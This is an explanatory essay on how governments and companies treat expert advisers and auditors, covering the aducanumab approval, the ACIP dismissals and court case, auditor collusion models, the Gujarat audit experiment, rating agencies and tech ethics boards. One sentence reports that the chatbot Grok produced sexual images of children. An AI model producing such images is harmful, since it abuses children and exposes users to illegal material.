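In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs about aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis found they were unlikely to succeed. A later analysis suggested a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. Ten of the 11 voting members said the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021.

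The FDA approved aducanumab on grounds that the committee had not voted on. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the agency can approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. FDA officials argued that this was enough for a disease with so few treatments, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

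Three committee members resigned. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, objected that the evidence was weak and that the FDA had switched to accelerated approval at the last minute. He later co-wrote the 2023 study of FDA votes.

The dispute over aducanumab was partly about the factual question of whether removing plaques slows Alzheimer's disease. It was also about values, since people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable when patients have few alternatives. The FDA changed the grounds for approval, which made it harder to tell how much its advisers disagreed with it on either point. Later events did not settle the dispute. Medicare largely limited coverage to patients in trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

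Other cases show the disagreement about values more clearly, because people can agree on the existing data and still disagree about whether patients should wait for more. Committees voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both without waiting.

### Dismissing a member: David Nutt

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommends how the law should classify illegal drugs. The government rejected its advice on cannabis in 2008 and on ecstasy in early 2009. The psychiatrist David Nutt, who became the council's chair between those two decisions, kept his post after the second. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him in October 2009, after the publication of a lecture in which Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD and criticised the government's decision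 on cannabis.

Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. He believed the public needed a clear message about drugs and that Nutt was confusing it. Nutt replied that he had been speaking as a scientist and that advisers could not give honest advice unless they could discuss the evidence in public. Within two weeks, five other members of the council had resigned.

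The underlying disagreement was about both facts and values. How much harm a drug does is largely a scientific question, but ministers also thought that a lower classification would suggest to young people that a drug was safe. However, Nutt lost his post over his right to speak publicly, since the government had tolerated the same views when he gave them as formal advice. Ministers have more to explain when their own adviser argues against a policy in the newspapers than when they reject a private recommendation.

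In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. Under them, advisers may publish their research and talk to the media, provided they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should normally meet a committee's chair before deciding to reject its advice, and should explain publicly why they rejected it. But both sides should also avoid undermining mutual trust, and Johnson could have accused Nutt of undermining it. The principles would have helped Nutt defend his lecture but would not have guaranteed that he kept his post.

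In 2011, Parliament gave ministers more control over who sits on the council by removing the requirement that its members include people from particular professions, such as medicine and chemistry. By then, Nutt had set up an independent committee on drugs with several former colleagues, and he continued his criticism after he stopped advising the government.

### Replacing the whole panel: US vaccine policy

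Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) on 9 June 2025. The panel advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Two weeks earlier, Kennedy had ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The federal judge Brian Murphy recounts in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the panel had no say in that order.

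Kennedy's stated reason was that the old panel was a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*. He also removed representatives of medical organisations from the panel's working groups, calling those organisations special interests. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing that he had bypassed the usual vetting to install people who shared his opposition to vaccines.

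The change of leader was enough to cause this conflict, even if the panel's own views had not drifted. Kennedy had inherited members chosen by earlier leaders, whose views were very different from his. He and the panel disagreed about facts, such as how often vaccines cause harm. They also disagreed about how to weigh rare harms against the benefits to other people, and how far to leave the choice to parents.

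Leaders have an extra reason to control who sits on an expert panel when its advice has legal consequences. Kennedy could not achieve much by ignoring the panel, because several laws depend on its recommendations. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. A programme for low-income children buys vaccines from a list that the panel draws up.

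The new members soon voted to recommend removing the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines and to replace the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccination with individual decisions. In December 2025 the hand-picked panel voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide on hepatitis B vaccination when the mother tests negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all these changes.

In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new panel. He relied on the heads of three other health agencies and on other countries' practices. The only explanation Murphy found in the record for bypassing the panel was that President Trump had asked for a quick review along those lines.

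### What the courts did

Murphy suspended most of these changes on 16 March 2026. His order covered the new appointments, the panel's votes and the January cuts (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). The ruling is provisional and is based on what the medical groups will probably prove.

A 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires the membership of such panels to be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints represented and the work to be done. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The government replied that all 15 had advanced degrees and came from many fields. Murphy accepted that many were experts, but not in the subject they were advising on.

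Government lawyers also argued that the courts had no power to review vaccine recommendations. Murphy asked one of them whether that would still be true if the CDC encouraged people to catch measles, and the lawyer said it would. Murphy disagreed, because Congress had told the government to prevent disease and had written the panel into several laws. But he found that the medical groups had not shown they would probably win their challenge to the COVID-19 order of May 2025, since it might not count as a final decision and later decisions might have replaced it.

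Both sides relied on the panel's advisory status. The government used it to argue that Kennedy could act without the panel. According to the government's *Defendants’ Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups also told the court that the panel was still mainly advisory, because its recommendations take effect only when the CDC's director adopts them. They needed this to be true because the law on balanced membership, which gave the panel its legal protection, applies only to advisory bodies.

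Kennedy then approved a new charter, which sets out the panel's task and who may join. Goodman (2026), in *RFK Jr.’s HHS rewrites rules governing key CDC vaccine committee*, reports that it directed members to look for gaps in vaccine safety research and consider the combined effects of all childhood vaccines. It also gave non-voting seats to groups that doubt the benefits of vaccines. The charter broadened the qualifications for membership, which could admit Kennedy's allies, according to the Associated Press' *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026). Kennedy's department called the renewal routine and said it did not signal a wider policy change. In June, a second charter narrowed the panel's role in recommending vaccines, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Its publisher, the Infectious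 Diseases Society of America, is one of the groups suing Kennedy.

The government appealed only against the block on its appointees. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer argued that the panel could not meet because a court might block any new members too. Some of the appeal judges also had doubts about the block, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to remove the appointees from their work.

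In November the department was still accepting nominations for new members. Earlier recommendations remained in force, but nobody could make new ones. In August 2026 the FDA approved the first flu vaccine based on mRNA, the technology in some COVID-19 vaccines, for adults aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* points out that private insurers do not have to cover it without the panel's recommendation.

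Medical societies have published their own vaccine schedules, which many doctors may trust more than the government's. When the paediatricians published theirs in August 2025, Kennedy warned that doctors whose recommendations differed from the CDC's would lose some legal protection against claims for vaccine injuries. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told a conference that the societies lacked the resources to replace a working federal panel. More than a year after Kennedy removed his critics, he had no advice from them or from the people he had chosen.

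### Abolishing the body: the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to help it understand scientific questions without depending on the president's experts. The office had its own staff and recruited a panel of outside advisers for each major study. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 election, and Congress ended the office's funding the following year.

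The Republican leaders had promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress. They argued that the office's reports often arrived too late to be useful, and that other bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences, could do the same work. The office's defenders answered that it cost only about $22 million a year and could save far more by preventing bad decisions. Some Republicans agreed, and one of them, Amo Houghton, led an unsuccessful attempt to save the office.

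Some of the office's critics also thought it leaned towards the Democrats. In 1984 it published a paper concluding that a perfect defence against Soviet missiles, which President Reagan hoped to build, was too unlikely to be a basis for policy. That dispute was about facts but had a strong political element. However, it came 11 years before the office closed, and it set the office against the president's plans rather than a recorded decision of Congress.

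This is therefore not clearly a case of divergence. The office usually set out several options without recommending one, so Congress had little to overrule. Its caution may have protected it from accusations of bias, but it also left the office without broad public support. In Carpenter's terms, it had a reputation for expertise but lacked the varied outside supporters who had protected the forest service. The stated reason for closing it was to save money, but the savings were small, so many members of Congress plausibly also placed little value on its advice.

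### Who quits and who stays

Governments may also lose experts without dismissing them. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models what happens when a president stops relying on career officials and makes policy centrally. It uses Gailmard and Patty's distinction between zealots, who care about policy, and slackers, who do not.

The president and an official each try to turn an aim into a workable proposal, and each is more likely to succeed the harder they work. If the president succeeds, he adopts his own proposal. If only the official succeeds, the president can accept the official's proposal or keep the existing policy. The official then decides whether to quit or to stay and carry out the resulting policy. An election follows, and the process repeats once.

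When a zealot quits, a slacker takes over and carries out the policy anyway. The zealot gets what the paper calls "clean hands", freedom from taking part in something they find wrong, but loses any influence over policy under the next president. A zealot therefore quits when the immediate loss from carrying out the policy is greater than the expected benefit of still being in office later.

Suppose that officials want stricter tunnel safety rules and a hostile minister has just loosened them by 2 points. In the model, staying to apply the looser rules costs each of these officials 2 points, however strict they would like the rules to be. What differs is how much they can gain by waiting. Suppose a friendlier minister, who wants the rules 7.5 points stricter than they were originally, has an even chance of winning the next election, and that the effort needed to guarantee a workable proposal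 is equivalent to losing 10 points. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| How much stricter the official wants the original rules | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.6 points | Quits |
| 7.5 points | 1.4 points | Quits |
| 15 points | 2.5 points | Stays |

The moderate officials leave, while the extreme one stays on to wait for a friendlier minister. By the time that minister arrives, the official who wanted exactly the same rules as the minister has gone. In the model, agencies end up with slackers and extremists if power keeps alternating between two parties with extreme policies.

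Central control also discourages the officials who remain, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Even so, the president always does at least as well by developing policy centrally, because two sources of proposals are better than one. The president gains most from this when officials are hostile. The damage falls mainly on a later president from the other party. Higher pay might persuade officials to stay, but each president would then be paying opponents to wait for a successor those opponents preferred.

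Cameron and de Figueiredo do not test the model. They mention reports that more than half of the career diplomats in the top two ranks had left the State Department by late 2017. They also cite research showing that departures rise when the presidency changes party, especially among senior officials and those whose views differ most from the new president's. The finding about officials with the most distant views seems at odds with the prediction that extremists are the most likely to wait.

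Demetre Daskalakis's resignation fits the model well. He ran the CDC's centre for immunisation and left in 2025 over the changes in vaccine policy, which he would have had to help carry out as a senior official. The president's request for a new childhood vaccine schedule, which officials from outside the CDC then recommended, also resembles the model's central policymaking.

The advisers who resigned over aducanumab and Nutt's dismissal did not have to carry out any policy. They may still have wanted to avoid being associated with government decisions, because a government can use its advisers' names to make those decisions look respectable. Daval and colleagues note that the FDA cites supportive votes to strengthen its credibility. But resigning was also a way to speak to the public, which the model does not include. In the model, people who quit lose all influence, whereas Nutt and Kesselheim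 continued to do research and criticise policy. Such people lose less by quitting than a career official does, so a leader who ignores a part-time panel may face more resignations than the model predicts.

Kennedy dismissed the old vaccine panel's members without giving them a choice between staying and quitting. He also chose their replacements, whereas in the model a slacker with no views on policy takes over. A leader who can pick the successors may end up with committed people from the other side, whom the next leader may want to dismiss in turn. Kennedy also faced some of the consequences himself rather than leaving them all to a successor. His own department could not get new recommendations because the law required a balanced panel and tied insurance coverage to its votes.

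## Do internal or external overseers report more truthfully?

Kennedy called the old vaccine panel a rubber stamp for industry. Auditors often face the same suspicion, because the organisations they check usually choose and pay them. An internal audit unit, unlike an external auditor, works inside the organisation whose controls it checks. It reports to the board, not to the managers.

Internal overseers generally see more because they know the staff and the systems and hear about problems early. They also cost little extra because they are already on the payroll, but their careers may depend on the people they check. External overseers have other clients and can more easily risk a quarrel, but they see less and may fear losing the fee. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, describes this dilemma in Japan, where shareholders elect a company auditor who has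 a great deal of inside information but may not be independent enough to supervise the managers objectively.

The advisers in the cheap-talk models could say anything, because nobody could verify their claims. An auditor can usually produce evidence, such as an invoice or a water sample, so the main danger is that the auditor will hide it.

### Why harsher penalties lead to bigger bribes

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company whose manager knows something that the shareholders do not. The shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs them nothing but may take a bribe from the manager to hide evidence, or an external auditor, who charges a fee but never takes bribes.

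Suppose the manager of a tunnelling company knows whether the rock on a new job is hard or soft, and the two are equally likely. Hard rock takes more work, so the shareholders accept slower progress. If the rock is soft, the manager could claim that it is hard and save effort worth 100. Without an auditor, the shareholders would have to pay the manager a bonus of 100 to admit that the rock is soft. Economists call this payment an information rent. The shareholders could reduce it by lowering both the target and the pay for hard rock, but then the company would dig less than it profitably could.

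Suppose an honest auditor examines the rock whenever the manager says it is hard, and the evidence is right 90% of the time. If the evidence points to soft rock, the manager pays a fine of 125. A truthful manager has a 10% chance of being fined by mistake, so the shareholders add 12.5 to the pay for hard rock. A lying manager would save 100 in effort and receive the extra 12.5, but would lose an average of 112.5 in fines. The manager then gains nothing by lying, so the shareholders can stop paying the bonus. On average, they recover the added 12.5 through mistaken fines.

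If the auditor can be bribed, a manager facing a fine of 125 will offer the auditor up to 125 to hide the evidence. The shareholders can prevent this by offering the auditor a reward of 125 for producing it. But the reward uses up the whole fine, so they no longer recover the extra pay. Preventing bribery therefore costs them 12.5 for each job in hard rock.

Doubling the fine to 250 would double the largest bribe, the reward and the cost of preventing bribery, without deterring any more lies. Kofman and Lawarrée concluded that shareholders should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if auditing is free and punishments are unlimited. They also found that output stays below its best level.

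They found auditors useful only when the auditors have good information and the manager is liable for large penalties. In the example, if the evidence were right only 60% of the time, the fine would have to be 500 to deter lying. Preventing bribery would then cost 200 for each job in hard rock, more than the bonus of 100 for each job in soft rock. If the manager could pay a fine of only 25, the shareholders would still need to offer a bonus of 80.

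The reward also gives the auditor a reason to accuse innocent managers. The example leaves this problem out by assuming that auditors can hide evidence but not invent it. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) makes a similar assumption and notes that economists had apparently not yet studied how auditors might frame or blackmail the people they check.

### Why occasional outside checks can be enough

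The external auditor in the 1993 model cannot be bribed, so the shareholders could use that auditor every time. If the fee is 50, this costs 50 for each job in hard rock, four times as much as rewarding the internal auditor.

Using both auditors costs less than using either alone. Suppose the internal auditor checks every claim, and the shareholders have the external auditor recheck one in five of the claims the internal auditor supports. The external auditor sees the same evidence, and an internal auditor who has hidden it loses 500. The manager will now pay at most 100 as a bribe, because the fine of 125 will still follow one time in five. The internal auditor will not accept less than 100, which is the average loss from taking a bribe. Bribery therefore just stops being worthwhile, and the shareholders do not need to pay a reward. The external checks cost 9 for each job in hard rock, compared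 with 12.5 for the reward.

Kofman and Lawarrée found that the best contract may include random external audits. But they assumed that external auditors are honest, so their result does not show that being outside a company makes people honest. In their 1996 paper, they drop this assumption and examine what a principal can do if every available overseer might take a bribe.

One way to get truthful reports is to send two overseers at once. If the manager has 100 to protect and splits it equally, he can offer each overseer at most 50. The principal promises that if only one overseer reports the truth, she will reward that one with more than 50 and penalize the other by more than 50. Each overseer then does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. This works only if the two cannot communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet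 repeatedly.

Two overseers also cost twice as much as one, so the principal could send a second only occasionally, after the first has reported nothing wrong. Kofman and Lawarrée found that this fails if the principal always or never tells the overseers which of them went first. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second overseer that they are second and the manager doesn't know when. An overseer who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can earn the reward by exposing it, so they will want a larger bribe than the manager is willing to offer.

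A principal may also decide to tolerate some bribery. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. If nearly all auditors are honest, those rewards may cost more than the occasional bribe.

### When the threat of an audit is not believable

Random audits deter a manager only if they expect the audits to happen. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, explains that a principal may no longer want to pay for an audit when the time comes. Others would also find it very hard to check whether the principal is auditing randomly at the promised rate.

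If the threat of audits deterred every false claim, shareholders would know every claim was true and would save money by not checking. A manager who foresaw this could start lying again. Suppose an accurate, honest audit costs 50 and exposing a false claim brings in 125. Auditing is then worthwhile only if at least 40% of claims are false, so some lying will continue. Khalil found in *Auditing Without Commitment* that a principal who cannot commit to a policy in advance audits more often than one who can.

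The problem is worse with an auditor who takes bribes. If shareholders must pay the auditor the whole 125 to outbid the manager, they gain nothing from an audit and will not order one, however many claims are false. A larger fine doesn't help, because the bribe grows with it. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that when shareholders cannot commit to audits in advance, an easily corrupted auditor can be useless, even if the sanctions for fraud are severe. This gives shareholders a reason to pay for an independent external auditor.

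A law that requires regular audits can supply the missing commitment, but it does not make the auditor honest. *Frequent audits and honest audits* (Bizzotto and De Chiara, 2022) found that more frequent audits require larger payments to keep the auditor honest.

### Collusion without a bribe

Auditors may hide bad news even if nobody offers them a bribe. In *Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994), an auditor earns more from a client than from the next best job, and the client's manager can dismiss them. The auditor may conceal a failing project to keep the work.

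A manager can credibly threaten to dismiss an auditor only if the dismissal would not alarm the shareholders too much. The manager therefore needs other plausible reasons for the dismissal, and can create them by giving the auditor additional tasks. Acemoglu also found this kind of collusion more likely when the auditor is the manager's subordinate or has little authority, and when there is little competition among auditors.

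This is a reason for internal auditors to report to the board. An external auditor has the same weakness as a subordinate if the managers decide whether to renew their contract.

Acemoglu's remedy is to pay auditors a flat fee and impose legal penalties on those who hide evidence. Bonuses can backfire because they make the job more valuable, which makes the auditor more afraid of losing it. But this drawback depends on whether the manager can dismiss the auditor, so a bonus for accuracy may work well if somebody else appoints the auditor.

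### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to undergo yearly environmental audits. Private auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help.

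Under the old system's rules, an audit firm could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certificate for false reporting. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

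The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
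- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. These showed how far the auditors' reports were from the true levels of pollution:

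| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors reported just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of dust readings were within the limit, but 59% of back-check readings were above it. Reporting a reading just below the limit made a plant look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

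In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so any tendency for better auditors to join that scheme does not explain the result. A general increase in the auditors' income cannot explain it either, since that would have affected their work at all plants.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants were at the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases when readings were over ten times the limit, but in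 fewer than 10% when they were less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the reduction, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They believe those readings were genuine because the same plants had poor records and high levels of other pollutants.

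The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if they had recently had a back-check at one. But neither comparison was randomized. Duflo and colleagues also thought that some of the changes would do little alone. For example, auditors could keep the extra pay and still lie if nobody checked them, and a reputation for leniency would remain valuable if plants could still choose their auditors.

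*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder, describes a related trial that roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. In the preliminary results, the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because several steps still remained between an inspection and a punishment.

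### A more accurate unit inside a rating agency

All the auditors in Gujarat were external, and they were unreliable under the old system. Evidence from a credit rating agency shows that an internal unit can be more accurate than colleagues who deal with clients.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks bundled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold investors shares that carried different levels of risk. The safest shares usually received AAA, the highest rating, which the banks needed to attract investors. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the work of two teams at one of the three leading credit rating agencies. The ratings team worked with the banks and helped to bring in business. The surveillance team monitored each CDO after its sale.

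Both teams used the same computer model but chose different assumptions. For 59% of 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007, the surveillance team assumed a higher correlation, meaning a greater risk that many loans would fail together. It assumed a lower correlation for 39%. It also rated the underlying loans and bonds at least one grade worse for 37% of the CDOs and at least one grade better for 10%.

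The CDOs whose correlation estimates rose most were more likely to lose their AAA ratings later. The surveillance team's lower grades for the loans and bonds did not separately predict these downgrades, so the evidence of greater accuracy comes mainly from the correlation estimates.

The surveillance team worked later, when a CDO's contents might have changed or been more complete. To limit this advantage, Griffin and Tang used only surveillance reports from the first 180 days. The differences remained for CDOs that were already complete at the time of sale, and for those from before 2007. Greater skill on the surveillance team could also explain the differences, but people in the industry generally believed that the ratings team had better pay and more staff.

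Griffin and Tang found little sign that the agency used the warnings. They estimate that about 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA-rated share that would have failed the agency's test if it had used the surveillance team's figures. This estimate is only suggestive, because they had to combine those figures with an older estimate from the ratings team. They also report that the agency had not downgraded these shares before the first surveillance report, but not what it did afterwards.

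Whether an overseer is internal or external depends on whom it is reviewing. The ratings team oversaw the banks' products from outside the banks, while the surveillance team oversaw the agency's own ratings from inside the agency.

A second outside opinion may not help if the same client pays for both. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA-rated shares rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. Other research on similar securities has found worse results with a single rating, so the evidence is mixed. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that two overseers will control each other. They do in Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 model, but there the principal sets the rewards for both overseers, whereas the banks paid both rating agencies.

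### Bias that auditors do not notice

In the economic models, auditors know the truth and decide whether to report it. Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. Such an auditor might interpret an ambiguous figure in the client's favour and sincerely believe the result.

If auditors who misreport do not think they are lying, the threat of punishment for lying will have less effect on them. Repeating their work could still reveal the errors, and weakening their ties to the client could remove the cause.

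Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment as a test of whether changing the audit market could overcome such ties. The auditors did become more truthful, but the new system also weakened the ties, since plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The Gujarat experiment is also better evidence about deliberate dishonesty than about unconscious bias, because an auditor who invents a reading without visiting the chimney is committing fraud.

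Unconscious bias is more plausible at the rating agency, where analysts had to judge how likely loans were to fail together. A team that wanted a sale to go ahead might honestly have found the lower estimate more convincing. Griffin and Tang's figures show a difference between the teams, but not whether anyone knew the estimates were too low.

### Does the overseer's location matter?

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that whether overseers are internal or external matters less than who selects, pays, checks and can dismiss them. The auditors were outsiders under both systems, and many of the same firms reported more truthfully when those arrangements changed. The limit on how many consecutive years an auditor could work for one plant had not made reports more truthful, perhaps because the plants still chose each replacement.

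Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

The rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied fits the claim less well. Two teams there had the same employer but produced different estimates. The teams differed in their work, since the ratings team had to win clients and keep them happy. An overseer's other duties therefore matter too. A board that asks its internal auditors to help sell a product may weaken their judgement even if it appoints and pays them properly.

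None of these studies directly compares insiders with outsiders who have the same appointer, pay, checks and job security. They show that outsiders can be unreliable and that some insiders are more reliable than others, but being inside or outside the organization could still affect how truthfully an overseer reports.

Whether an overseer is internal or external probably matters most for what it can find out. In Gujarat, an auditor could sample smoke and waste water during a short visit, and another team could repeat the measurement days later. Few organisations are as easy to check. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors may need assignments of more than a year because they need time to learn a client's books. People who audit AI developers may need time for similar reasons. The harder an organisation is to understand from outside, the stronger the case for an internal unit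 that its managers cannot dismiss, checked occasionally by outsiders those managers did not choose.

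## What happens when a technology company's expert body objects?

Technology companies have given their expert bodies very different powers. Some can only advise, Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, and some directors and trustees can remove the people in charge. In several of the best-known disputes, legal power did not decide the outcome, and advisers won or directors lost.

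### Councils that can only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and Google closed the council nine days after announcing it. The council had not yet met, so it never had a chance to object to anything Google did.

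Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that advised it for several years. In 2019 the board opposed facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop such attacks. The board objected publicly. Axon paused the project within days, but nine members resigned anyway, saying they had lost faith in the company as a partner.

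OpenAI's well-being council had no more power than these two bodies. At the January 2026 meeting, its members warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to take part. OpenAI's reasons for going ahead were partly about values. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to "treat adult users like adults", and some employees compared a ban on erotica to past bans on gay and transgender content. Altman had also suggested that erotica would probably bring in more users and revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

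Employees had resisted the idea long before the council existed. OpenAI's safety staff wrote the company's first ban on erotic content in late 2021, after a text-adventure game built on its technology had steered players into scenes of sexual violence. In 2024 some employees and executives proposed a range of pornographic products. Others replied that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the proposals did not go ahead.

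In March 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch, saying that other products came first. People familiar with the decision also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. One problem was the system for guessing users' ages, which at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let about 12 million of them into erotic chats.

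OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely later that month because it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Employees had questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission, and investors thought the likely gain too small for the risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that investors became alarmed after Grok, a rival chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of children.

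The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but it is hard to show that they caused it. OpenAI had heard their objections in January and decided to proceed. The newspaper revealed those objections after the company had announced the delay but before it announced the indefinite hold, so the publicity could have affected only the hold. OpenAI's final reason, the need for research on emotional attachment, was close to one of the council's warnings. The advisers may have influenced employees who then influenced the managers, or both groups may have seen the same danger independently.

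### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt, as Tolomia explains in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026).

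The board has more protection from Meta than most of the panels in earlier sections had from the leaders they served. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own, according to a founding member's Just Security article, *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. An irrevocable trust funds the board, so Meta cannot take back what it has already paid in. But Meta is the trust's only contributor, and had given the board more than $280 million by May 2026.

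The board's power to make binding rulings works, but it affects few posts. For example, Meta removed a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, then restored it after the board overturned the decision. The board has issued a little over 200 such rulings in about five years, while people post billions of items on Meta's platforms every day. Its recommendations matter more because a change of policy can affect all of those posts.

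Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, though answering a recommendation does not mean adopting it. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part", by the board's own count. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says Meta "implemented" the same percentage, which sounds more impressive because it leaves out "in part".

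Meta classifies its answers differently, labeling each recommendation as one it will implement fully, implement in part, assess for feasibility or take no further action on, with a separate label for work it already does. A recommendation to do something Meta already does may be good advice, but it has not changed anything. Partial adoption can also leave out the part the company most disliked. The 75% is therefore better evidence that Meta takes the board seriously than that the board changed Meta's plans in three-quarters of cases. As with the FDA's committees, members may also avoid proposing what they expect the company to refuse.

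Meta now tells users more clearly when it has removed their posts because a government says they break local law, one of the changes it credits to the board. Over a year, the share of affected users it notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram (Turner gives no further breakdown). This is a real improvement for users, and it required little of Meta.

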